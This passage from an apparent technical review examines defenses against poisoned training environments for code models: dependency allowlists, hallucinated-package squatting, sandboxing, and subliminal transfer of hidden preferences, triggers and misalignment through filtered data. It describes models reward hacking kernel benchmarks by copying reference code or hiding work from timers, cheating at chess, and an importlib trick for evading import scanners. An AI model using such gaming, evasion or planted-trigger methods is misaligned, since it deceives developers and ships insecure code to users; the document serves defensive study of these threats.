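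For training, they left out the final language-model judge and withheld the security reward only when the crash check or a fixed rule found a violation. They warn that frequent false alarms would push the model toward overly defensive code that works less well. A size penalty pushes the other way, so a developer who combined it with the security reward would have to balance the two.

One way to combine them is to compare sizes only among patches that pass both the functional tests and the security checker. An insecure patch that the checker caught could then not beat a secure one by being shorter. Nobody appears to have trained a model this way. The method would still favor omissions that the checker missed, and a checker with 21 fixed rules will miss some.

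## What does a dependency allowlist stop, and at what price?

An attacker who wants a model to recommend a certain package needs only one import line, which fits within almost any limit on the size of an edit. A *dependency allowlist* is a fixed list of the external packages that code may import or install. During training, an answer that uses any other package fails, even if its results are right.

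### Four levels of restriction

The loosest allowlist lists only package names. It permits every version of each package, including old versions with known security holes and any version published later.

A stricter list gives an exact version of each package and a *hash* of its files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. If someone hijacks a maintainer's account and publishes a malicious new version, as in the attack on `eslint-config-prettier`, the training machines won't install it. The hash shows that the files are the ones the developer approved, but not that they are safe.

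The developer can also restrict which functions the code may call inside an approved package, and cut off network access during training so that the code cannot download packages or send data out.

Even the loosest list removes a lot of freedom in choosing packages. PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, had 706,618 names when Liu, Liu and colleagues copied its index for *PackMonitor* (2026). A free choice among them carries about 19.4 bits of information, while a choice from a list of 40 carries 5.3. But a dependency allowlist can't stop version C of the averaging function, which copies its input to a file without importing anything. Only a rule about functions or file access would stop it.

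### Names that models invent

The best-studied threat of this kind is *slopsquatting*, which doesn't require a poisoned environment. Language models often recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register those names and wait for someone to install them.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package didn't exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. For 43% of those prompts, the same name came back every time, so an attacker can find promising names just by querying a model.

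Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study on five newer models, which invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. All five invented the same 104 names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a much higher rate, 24.7% for Python, across eight other current models, some of them very small. Adding retrieved information to the prompt lowered that rate to 11.5%.

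A prompt that names a fake package is even more dangerous. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a JavaScript package that didn't exist. Of 17 models, 16 responded as if it did, and one of them supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. A poisoned task can name a fake package in the same way.

People do register such names. According to tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026), a security researcher published an empty package under a commonly invented Python name. The package drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months and appeared in the install instructions of a major technology company's open-source project. Another invented name, `react-codeshift`, spread to 237 code repositories through copied instructions for coding agents. A researcher at the security company Aikido registered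 the name before an attacker did, and the package still got a couple of downloads a day.

Registration seems to be rare, though. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of the 25 hosted malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Ordinary RLVR should discourage some of this, because a program that imports a missing package crashes and fails its tests. But the tests don't cover an install command in the explanation around the code. They also don't help if the attacker's package is installed in the environment.

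### Enforcing the list

The simplest way to enforce an allowlist is to read the import statements in an answer without running it. This is easy to get around:

```python
import importlib
parser = importlib.import_module("attacker" + "_yaml")
```

If a program loads a forbidden package through `importlib`, a scanner finds only `importlib`, which is part of Python. The program can also load the package indirectly, by importing an approved package or a helper file from the sample project that imports it.

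Import statements don't reliably identify packages either. They name *modules*, the pieces of code inside a package, and Spracklen and colleagues point out that a module's name need not match its package's. For example, `import yaml` loads a module from the PyYAML package. Churilov had to remove 26 names from an earlier list of invented names because they came from correct imports of this kind. An allowlist that ignores this difference would reject such working code. It could also accept harmful code, because two packages can contain modules with the same name, and a file called `yaml.py` in the project folder normally takes priority over the installed module.

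A *private package index* is a server that holds only approved files. If the installer can use only this server, it can't fetch an unlisted package. If the installer also checks a public registry, it may pick the wrong file. Churilov describes a 2021 disclosure by the researcher Birsan showing that a package manager can silently replace a company's internal package with a public one of the same name.

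The strongest method is to run each answer in a sandbox, an isolated system with only the approved packages installed and no network connection. Importing anything else fails at run time, however the code disguises the import. The model could still paste a forbidden package's source code into its answer, but that takes far more text than an import line. The developer also has to build the sandbox, because if the supplier provides it with the supplier's own package already installed, importing that package will work.

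Cutting off the network can hide code that tries to leak data. Suppose a program tries to send its input to an outside address and ignores any error. In the sandbox, the attempt fails, the program carries on and the tests pass, so the answer gets the full reward. After deployment, the same code sends the data. The sandbox should record attempts to use the network, and the developer should fail any answer that makes one without a reason.

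PackMonitor uses constrained decoding to enforce the allowlist after `pip install`. Invented package names in these commands fell to zero for all five models tested, as the method guarantees, and generation took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, didn't change, but these problems rarely need an install command, so the result is little evidence about whether the allowlist harms performance. Liu and colleagues tested only install commands, not import statements, dependency files or package versions.

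### One task under an allowlist

Suppose the task is to read a YAML settings file and return the number of retries. The allowlist contains two packages that can read YAML, PyYAML and ruamel.yaml. The table applies when the allowlist is successfully enforced and the tests use ordinary settings files.

| What the answer uses | Names only | Names, versions and hashes | Approved functions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
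| `attacker_yaml`, an unlisted package | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| ruamel.yaml rather than PyYAML | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| PyYAML 5.3, an outdated version | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| PyYAML's `unsafe_load` function | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The allowlist blocks the first answer completely. Whenever the policy tries the attacker's package, it gets no reward, so its preference for that package should fade, at least on tasks like this one.

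An outdated dependency is a security risk. Before version 5.4, for example, PyYAML's `full_load` function could run code hidden in a settings file. An allowlist of exact versions prevents this if the developer chose a safe version and keeps the list up to date.

The function `unsafe_load` can run code hidden in the file it parses, in any version of the library. On an ordinary file it returns the same result as `safe_load`, so both get the same reward. A supplier can change this by adding a test file that makes the parser build a Python object by calling a function. `safe_load` rejects such a file and `unsafe_load` accepts it, so only answers that use `unsafe_load` earn reward, and the model learns to write a security hole. The allowlist doesn't stop this because every import is on it, and the added file could pass for a thorough test.

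Banning `unsafe_load` would expose this, because then no answer could pass. But the ban also has to cover PyYAML's general `load` function, which is safe or unsafe depending on one of its arguments, so a list of function names isn't enough to separate the two uses.

### Preferences among approved packages

A preference for ruamel.yaml over PyYAML passes at every level of the table. It may be harmless, but such a preference could benefit a vendor whose product is on the list or an attacker who knows of a flaw in an approved package.

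It would also be hard to notice, because models already strongly prefer certain libraries. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library without saying which. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The instruction to use a library probably explains some of this, although other wordings produced similar preferences.

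The researchers also asked each model 100 times to start a deep learning project. Claude 3.5 Sonnet imported PyTorch every time, while Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 Coder always imported its competitor TensorFlow. These models are old now, and nobody suggests that anyone planted their preferences, but a planted preference could look the same.

A developer can count a model's imports before and after training on each supplier's environment, and investigate any large shift. This is more reliable than asking the model which library it recommends, because Twist and colleagues found that models' recommendations were a weak guide to the libraries they used in code. An attacker may find it hard to cause a large shift if the model always imports PyTorch and so never samples TensorFlow.

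### Forbidding library calls in kernel training

Training models to write GPU kernels shows what happens when an environment restricts which functions code can call. A *kernel* is a small program that runs an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. The model typically receives working code that uses PyTorch's operations and has to write a faster kernel. The verifier compares the outputs on random inputs and measures the speed. A call to PyTorch would also give the right output, so developers forbid such calls to make the model learn to write kernels. The rule is the same as one meant to stop an attacker.

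*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gave each correct answer a reward of 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch. A copy of the PyTorch code is correct and runs at about the same speed, so it would get about 1.3. If one answer in a group of 16 is a copy and the rest are broken kernels, the copy gets an advantage of +3.87.

In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference code or disguised a call to it. A 32-billion-parameter model did better, but on tasks with several steps it wrote kernels for the simple ones and left the slow convolution step to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used a PyTorch functional operator. The final model solved 82% of new tasks in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 56% before training, and the average speed of its best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's. The researchers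 don't report a matching run without the rule, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the rule.

A rule about the program's text worked less well. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier system, AutoTriton, which gave zero reward to code without the label `@triton.jit`. The label marks a function as a kernel in Triton, a language for GPU programming. The trained model still cheated in about 10% of cases on one set of tasks, for instance by writing a labeled kernel and never calling it.

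*Dr. Kernel* recorded which kernels actually ran and rejected any answer that ran none, which is equivalent to enforcing an allowlist in the sandbox rather than by reading imports. A model could still pass this check by writing a kernel for one trivial sum and leaving the rest to PyTorch, so the paper added rewards based on where the program spent its time. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which any forbidden fallback to PyTorch's operators counts as a failure.

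Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, combined an analysis of which code a program can reach with a language model that checked for cheating. GPT-5's share of correct kernels rose from 43.7% to 77.0% in training. This increase reflects the whole method, not the restriction alone.

A ban on library calls also doesn't protect the timer. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), models moved work to parallel GPU queues that the timer didn't monitor, which made slow code look fast. These tricks spread because they earned reward, not because anyone planted them, so a developer should expect models to find gaps in an allowlist during training even without an attacker.

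### What the list costs

The strictest allowlist permits no external packages. It would rule out 813 of the 1,140 reference solutions (71%) in BigCodeBench, the source of the tasks in the library study. Some of those tasks can be solved without external packages, but a task that asks for a pandas DataFrame requires pandas.

A short allowlist avoids most of this drawback on benchmarks. The reference solutions for the 525 tasks that Twist and colleagues selected used only 34 libraries in total. Open-ended work draws on a wider range. More than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads each in July 2025, and a list of 40 would cover fewer than 1% of them. Approving a package also means approving its dependencies. For example, pandas requires NumPy and a package for handling dates.

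When a package is missing from the list, the model has to write its own replacement, which is often worse. The GPT-5 model trained to write kernels beat PyTorch's compiler on only 21.8% of problems, and on another 55% its kernels worked but weren't faster. In a program that cleans untrusted web pages or encrypts messages, a homemade replacement could create a security hole. Writing a replacement also makes the edit longer, so it would increase any penalty on size.

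Allowlists go out of date quickly. PyPI had about 573,000 packages in Spracklen's study and, according to Churilov, about 857,000 in July 2026. Without updates, a list rejects useful new packages and still allows old versions with known flaws. Frequent updates reduce both problems but give an attacker more chances to get malicious code approved.

The way a model is taught the list can also affect its coding ability. Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on their own answers with the invented packages removed. One of them, DeepSeek Coder, then invented packages less often, with the rate falling from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its HumanEval score fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. The training answers were lists of packages rather than programs, which may explain much of the damage. Reinforcement learning on complete programs might avoid it.

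A model trained under a narrow allowlist may also apply the restriction where it makes no sense. If it has learned never to call PyTorch's operators, it could write its own matrix multiplication in an ordinary research script, where one library call would be faster and easier to read. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. As a precaution, the developer can vary the list between tasks and state it in the prompt, so that the model learns to follow the list it is given.

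### Who curates the list?

A public registry can't serve as an allowlist because anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and Churilov notes that neither reviews first-time uploads. Spracklen and colleagues reject the complete registry as an allowlist because an attacker can register an invented name, which immediately puts it on the list. PackMonitor used the complete PyPI index, so it would allow such a package, but its software also accepts a shorter list.

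Popularity is a better criterion, but Spracklen and colleagues call a list of known good packages a blunt tool that needs constant checking. A minimum age would help against newly registered names. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) goes further and counts any package first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff as invented. The model can't have learned of such a package in training, so it must have guessed the name unless the prompt supplied it.

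Human curators also make mistakes. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* describes a malicious npm package called `unused-imports`, which is easy to confuse with the genuine `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. A second reviewer and a link to the project's official page would catch many such errors.

As with canonical forms, the developer, not the environment's supplier, should make the final decision about which packages to allow. Suppliers can propose additions, since they know what their tasks need. A package that several unrelated suppliers use in their tasks is fairly safe to add, but the developer should look more closely at one that only a single supplier's tasks require, especially if that supplier also publishes it.

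Even an honest curator influences what the model will recommend. If the list contains PyYAML but not ruamel.yaml, training will teach the model to use PyYAML every time. A vendor might have poisoned the environment to get the same result. Companies would have a reason to lobby for a place on the list, and new projects would find it harder to gain users. Publishing the list and the reasons for each entry would at least let outsiders object.

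## Can a poison travel inside answers that are already canonical?

An allowlist can't stop a model from preferring one approved package to another. Any format that permits more than one answer leaves the model a similar choice, even if every answer is in canonical form. Experiments since 2025 have used such choices to pass on a fondness for owls, a hidden trigger and a habit of cheating at chess. Most of them trained one model to imitate another model's text, which differs from RLVR in important ways, but a few are closer to RLVR.

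### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the *teacher*, to love cats and think about them all the time.
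2. They ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with random three-digit numbers.
3. Software discards every reply that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the same model, the *student*, learns to imitate the remaining replies without seeing the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favorite animal.

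Nief and colleagues trained a student model on 10,000 replies from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had told to love wolves. When training and testing both used Qwen's default instruction, which gives the model's name and maker, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When both used an instruction that called the model ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%.

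The filter keeps out words, but it doesn't restrict which numbers the teacher picks. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) asked the teacher for exactly ten two-digit numbers, separated by spaces, with leading zeros where needed. Each number has only one spelling in this format, so a formatter would have nothing to change. But the teacher still chooses among 100 numbers ten times, which leaves about 66 bits of freedom per reply. Students of a teacher that loved cats named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model.

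An attacker would have poor control over the result, though. When the teacher hated cats, its students still named a cat as an animal they love 39% of the time. But students named crimson as their favorite color 65% of the time when the teacher loved it and only 3% of the time when the teacher hated it.

The effect also extends to related traits. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared 30 traits at a time and found that in 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Besides numbers, their teachers wrote the names of chemical elements, worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and Python code. The solutions and code are much closer to the material that developers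 use before RLVR.

Such a preference can be hard to detect because it may depend on the context. When Nief and colleagues trained the wolf students with Qwen's default instruction but left it out of the test, mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. A developer who tested the model only without the instruction could easily have missed the preference.

### Competing explanations

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that unrelated tokens, such as "owl" and "087", become *entangled* in a model, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. A teacher model that favors owls would therefore write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would favor owls more.

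Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, instead point to *divergence tokens*, the places in a reply where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens. These make up about 5% to 18% of the tokens, but leaving them out of training mostly removes the effect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) supports this. It compares each token's probability with and without the trait, and reports that five tokens per sequence account for about 70% of the total difference.

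Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a direction in the model's internal activations. They averaged a model's activations with and without an instruction to love an animal, then subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a *steering vector*, which pushes the model toward the trait when added to its activations. Numbers from a teacher steered with this vector, without any instruction, passed on the trait. Removing the vector from an instructed teacher prevented nearly all of the transfer.

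Divergence tokens and steering vectors can both be part of the explanation, because divergence tokens concern where the signal is in the text and steering vectors concern how the student absorbs it. Entanglement fits less well. Blank and colleagues note that Schrodi's group still found transfer when it trained students only on tokens that weren't entangled. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) found that the similarity between a model's stored vectors for animals and numbers predicted its behavior less well in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in an 8-billion-parameter one, though it studied prompting rather than training.

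Researchers also disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues concluded that it also needs an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Cloud and colleagues had found transfer only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

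*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports exceptions to all three claims. A small Pythia model acquired a preference when the researchers trained all its weights with a plain optimizer. Preferences also passed between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though usually much more weakly. Between copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% of runs did so, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

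Madl (2026) argues in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the route a trait takes to the student depends on the trait and the training setup, so an audit designed for one route may miss another. In one experiment, the training signal left out a company's name, but the student's probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average. Similar words carried the preference, so a list of banned words would not have stopped it.

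### Shuffling the numbers

Tang and colleagues tested whether the order and context of the numbers matter. They collected the first number from each of 10,000 replies by a biased teacher and counted how often each number appeared. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's replies with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts, so that no number depended on the prompt or on its neighbors.

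In three versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, students trained on these artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer across four traits. In four OLMo models with a billion parameters, they kept only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of instruction-tuned models found that similar changes largely eliminated the transfer. The share of the preference that depends on frequency alone therefore varies greatly between models.

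Where frequency does carry the preference, checking answers one at a time won't reveal it. Suppose an unbiased model writes "87" in 1.0% of positions and the teacher writes it in 1.2%. That difference is too small to see in a single list of ten numbers. Over 10,000 lists, though, the expected counts are 1,000 and 1,200, and chance would typically shift the unbiased model's count by only about 31. A developer with a clean set of lists for comparison could spot the excess. Sorting the numbers within each list to make it more canonical would not change the counts.

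### Triggers, cheating and misalignment

Number lists can also pass on behavior that appears only under certain conditions. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They then trained a student on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names the teacher had seen, 20.2% of prompts with new female names, and none of the prompts with male names.

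They also tested a chess task in which the model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They steered a teacher to cheat and trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unsteered teacher, or of one steered in a random direction, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

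In both experiments, the students learned from the numbers the teacher wrote and from its probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. A text-only filter doesn't check those probabilities. An attacker who uploads a dataset normally supplies only text, and a text-only version of the French experiment used 4.5 million sequences.

More worrying traits can spread this way too. Cloud and colleagues found that students inherited misalignment, here meaning a tendency to give harmful or untruthful answers, from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code and written reasoning, as Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*.

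A planted habit can be small enough to fit inside a canonical answer. For example, requiring a multiple-choice answer to be a single letter doesn't stop a model from favoring B. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for one answer letter passed to students in seven of eight models, with shifts ranging from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

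### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) replaced the numbers with ordinary text. The teacher models, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1, answered prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 general instructions. The researchers told each teacher to answer briefly and to write with a positive view of a target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

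They then removed any answer that matched one of about 100 search patterns for the target. They also had GPT-5.1-mini rate each answer three times, and discarded the answer if any rating indicated even slight positive sentiment. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. For example, the answer to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit was "59°".

To measure the effect, the researchers asked the trained models 50 versions of "Name your favourite ...". Models trained on short answers from a teacher without the hidden preference almost never named the target, while most of those trained on the poisoned answers named it often. Unlike most number sequences, the poisoned answers also passed on the preference between different model families. Gemma's answers led Qwen3-14B to name Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12% of the time, while the figures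 for the newer Gemma 4 were 6% and 38%, a difference that an attacker would have had trouble predicting.

Before training the students, the researchers tried to clean the data. In one test, they gave a language model a full description of the attack, including the target, and asked it to find the poisoned samples. It flagged at most 5.8% of them. In another, a language model paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often the students named the target after training on Gemma's answers. The first figure in each group is a baseline, from removing 10% of the answers at random.

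| Target | GPT-4.1: random removal / informed filter / paraphrase | GPT-4.1 mini: random removal / informed filter / paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% / 66% / 44% | 66% / 46% / 32% |
| Reagan | 80% / 64% / 60% | 78% / 68% / 24% |
| Stalin | 33% / 22% / 8% | 59% / 55% / 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% / 56% / 44% | 36% / 32% / 52% |

On average, paraphrasing lowered the rate from 57% to 39% for GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% for GPT-4.1 mini. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which understates them. Paraphrasing didn't stop the attack, but it did more than a filter set to look for exactly the right thing.

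In one of the examples, paraphrasing removed a British term but kept the teacher's choice of items. Asked for three often forgotten tasks for a party, the pro-British teacher wrote "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." The paraphrase was "Bags of ice. Trash bags. Extension cords." A stricter normalizer for wording would also leave the choice of items unchanged.

The mechanism is unclear. Draganov and colleagues suspect that different models learn similar links between subtle wording and the target, which would explain why the preference can cross model families. They also tried using steering vectors to create the teacher's preference. The steered teacher's answers openly praised the target, but training on them raised mentions of the target and similar subjects to less than 20% in most settings. This result fits poorly with Blank and colleagues' explanation of transfer through number sequences.

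### A trigger made of ordinary prose

Draganov and colleagues tried to add a trigger, so that the student would favor Catholicism whenever a prompt hinted at Reagan. They had a pro-Reagan model paraphrase the prompts and a pro-Catholic model write the answers. They then filtered out open references to Reagan and Catholicism and mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones.

The poison worked to some extent in all four trained models. Mentioning the United States made the models name Catholicism more often than unrelated words did, and mentioning Reagan had a larger effect. The trigger still worked after the informed filter and paraphrasing. The reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target, worked much worse.

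Checking the finished model was more useful for the version without a trigger. With direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judging model flagged something as off in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. These questions worked much less well on models with a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

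### Facts as a poison

Some poisons are in the content of an answer rather than the teacher's phrasing. Draganov and colleagues cite *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on facts about Hitler and the model adopted a Hitler persona. A required format would not prevent this, because short factual answers can already be canonical. The attacker can still choose which questions to include.

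These datasets are easier to catch because their content is visible. Given a description of the attack, which a developer would not have in practice, a language model flagged every sample in the Hitler dataset and in another of Betley's datasets, about Israeli dishes. A simpler test for unusually frequent words found all of the Hitler samples but none of those about dishes.

An attacker may be able to plant a poison just by choosing the questions, even if they share no visible theme. Zhao and Zhong mention work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which data selection alone transmitted a hidden trait. A developer who standardizes the form of every answer should therefore also check where the questions came from.

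### Open and closed questions

The best direct evidence that narrowing the accepted answers helps comes from another of Draganov's experiments. A language model rated each Alpaca prompt by how many different answers would be reasonable. "Tell me a story" is very open, while an arithmetic question is nearly closed. The researchers trained Gemma 3 on 5,000 poisoned answers that favored Catholicism, drawn from either the most open prompts or moderately open ones.

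The model named Catholicism more than 50% of the time with the open prompts and less than 20% of the time with the middling ones. The number of examples was the same, so the difference came from the prompts or the answers they allowed. Open prompts may also lead to longer answers, which would give the student more text to learn from, so openness may not explain the whole gap.

Adding poisoned answers to nearly closed prompts made the open-prompt attack significantly stronger than adding clean examples did. Even an answer as short as "59°" left the teacher some choice, since it could also have written "59 degrees" or "59°F". If a normalizer allowed only one text for each correct answer, a biased teacher's correct answers would be identical to an unbiased teacher's. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with such a strict normalizer.

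Askin and colleagues found a similar gap between open and closed material. They trained Llama 3.1 teachers to give bad advice or misleading critiques on medicine or sports, then passed the teachers' influence to students through either harmless open-ended prompts or mathematics problems. The mathematics set was more than six times as large. The table shows the share of the students' answers that were coherent but misaligned, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

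| How the student learned | Open-ended prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Writing its own text while the teacher scored each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The mathematics problems passed on far less misalignment, but they still passed on some. The open-ended prompts covered the same kinds of work as the test, including advice and critiques, which may explain part of the gap.

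In another experiment, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the dataset's own reference solutions, which the teacher had not influenced. The student's misalignment rate still reached 21.8%, compared with 28.0% in the corresponding run with solutions written by the teacher. Canonical text offers little protection if an untrusted model also supplies probabilities for the student to match.

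### When the model learns from its own answers

Imitation gives an attacker an advantage that ordinary RLVR doesn't, because the training text comes from the attacker's model rather than from the policy. Draganov and colleagues did not test their attack with reinforcement learning.

Learning from its own text doesn't automatically protect a model, as the last row of the table shows. That row covers *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes an answer and learns to favor tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. Askin and colleagues tried removing the student's misaligned answers before each update, which left 80% to 85% of all its answers. In the Qwen model they tested, the misalignment rate was about the same as without the filter, so the teacher's scores on harmless answers were enough to pass on the misalignment. But those scores cover every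 token, while an RLVR verifier usually gives one pass or fail for the whole answer.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a setup closer to RLVR. They trained two small models with GRPO to write lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. An answer that broke the format got the lowest reward in its group of eight, much like the rejection rule described earlier. A judge model scored the other answers by the log of the probability it assigned to each list. The judge was usually a copy of the same model that the researchers had prompted or fine-tuned to favor a particular animal.

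Each comparison used two copies of the student, each trained with a judge that loved a different animal. In 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, list type and animals, the student's preference moved significantly toward its judge's animal. Some of those 17 combinations used only numbers. Loving a certain animal gave a judge a slight bias toward larger or smaller numbers, and the student learned from that bias.

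The effects were small. A mid-sized effect changed the relative probability of the two animals by about 7%, and the animals the students named in sampled answers shifted in only two combinations. A judge with a strong preference for harshness also moved a Qwen student's descriptions of itself toward harshness, but the student's choices based on those preferences changed by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi detected no significant transfer from judges of another model family or from larger judges.

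The experiment also shows that transfer depended on the difference between the two judges' scores. In two combinations, Kim and Choi removed this difference and kept everything the scores had in common. The students moved as far from their starting point as before, but the preference no longer transferred. Replacing the scores with ranks had no detectable effect on transfer, so the order in which a judge ranks the answers is enough to transfer the preference.

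An RLVR verifier conveys less information than a judge that ranks answers. A judge can put eight answers in 40,320 orders, while a pass or fail for each gives only 256 patterns. If the task has a single correct integer and the verifier receives only the submitted integer, the correct answers are identical, so it can't rank them by a hidden preference. The danger is greater when many answers are valid and a language model grades them, as with prose or code quality. A strict format would not help much there, because Kim and Choi's students already had to follow one.

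A pass-or-fail judge might still transmit a trait if it passed its preferred answers slightly more often. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would be enough when the answers are canonical. The RLVR backdoor described earlier was simpler because its harmful text was outside the checked answer.

For now, the supervised training that often precedes RLVR looks like the easier target. Its worked solutions are text, often from another model, and formatting them doesn't change which numbers, examples or methods they use. However, the attacker may need to supply a large share of them. In Draganov's tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so success depended on the proportion, not the number. Schrodi and colleagues found that mixing data from several teacher models mostly suppressed the effect in number sequences. Drawing worked solutions from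 several unrelated models therefore gives a developer some protection that no answer format provides.
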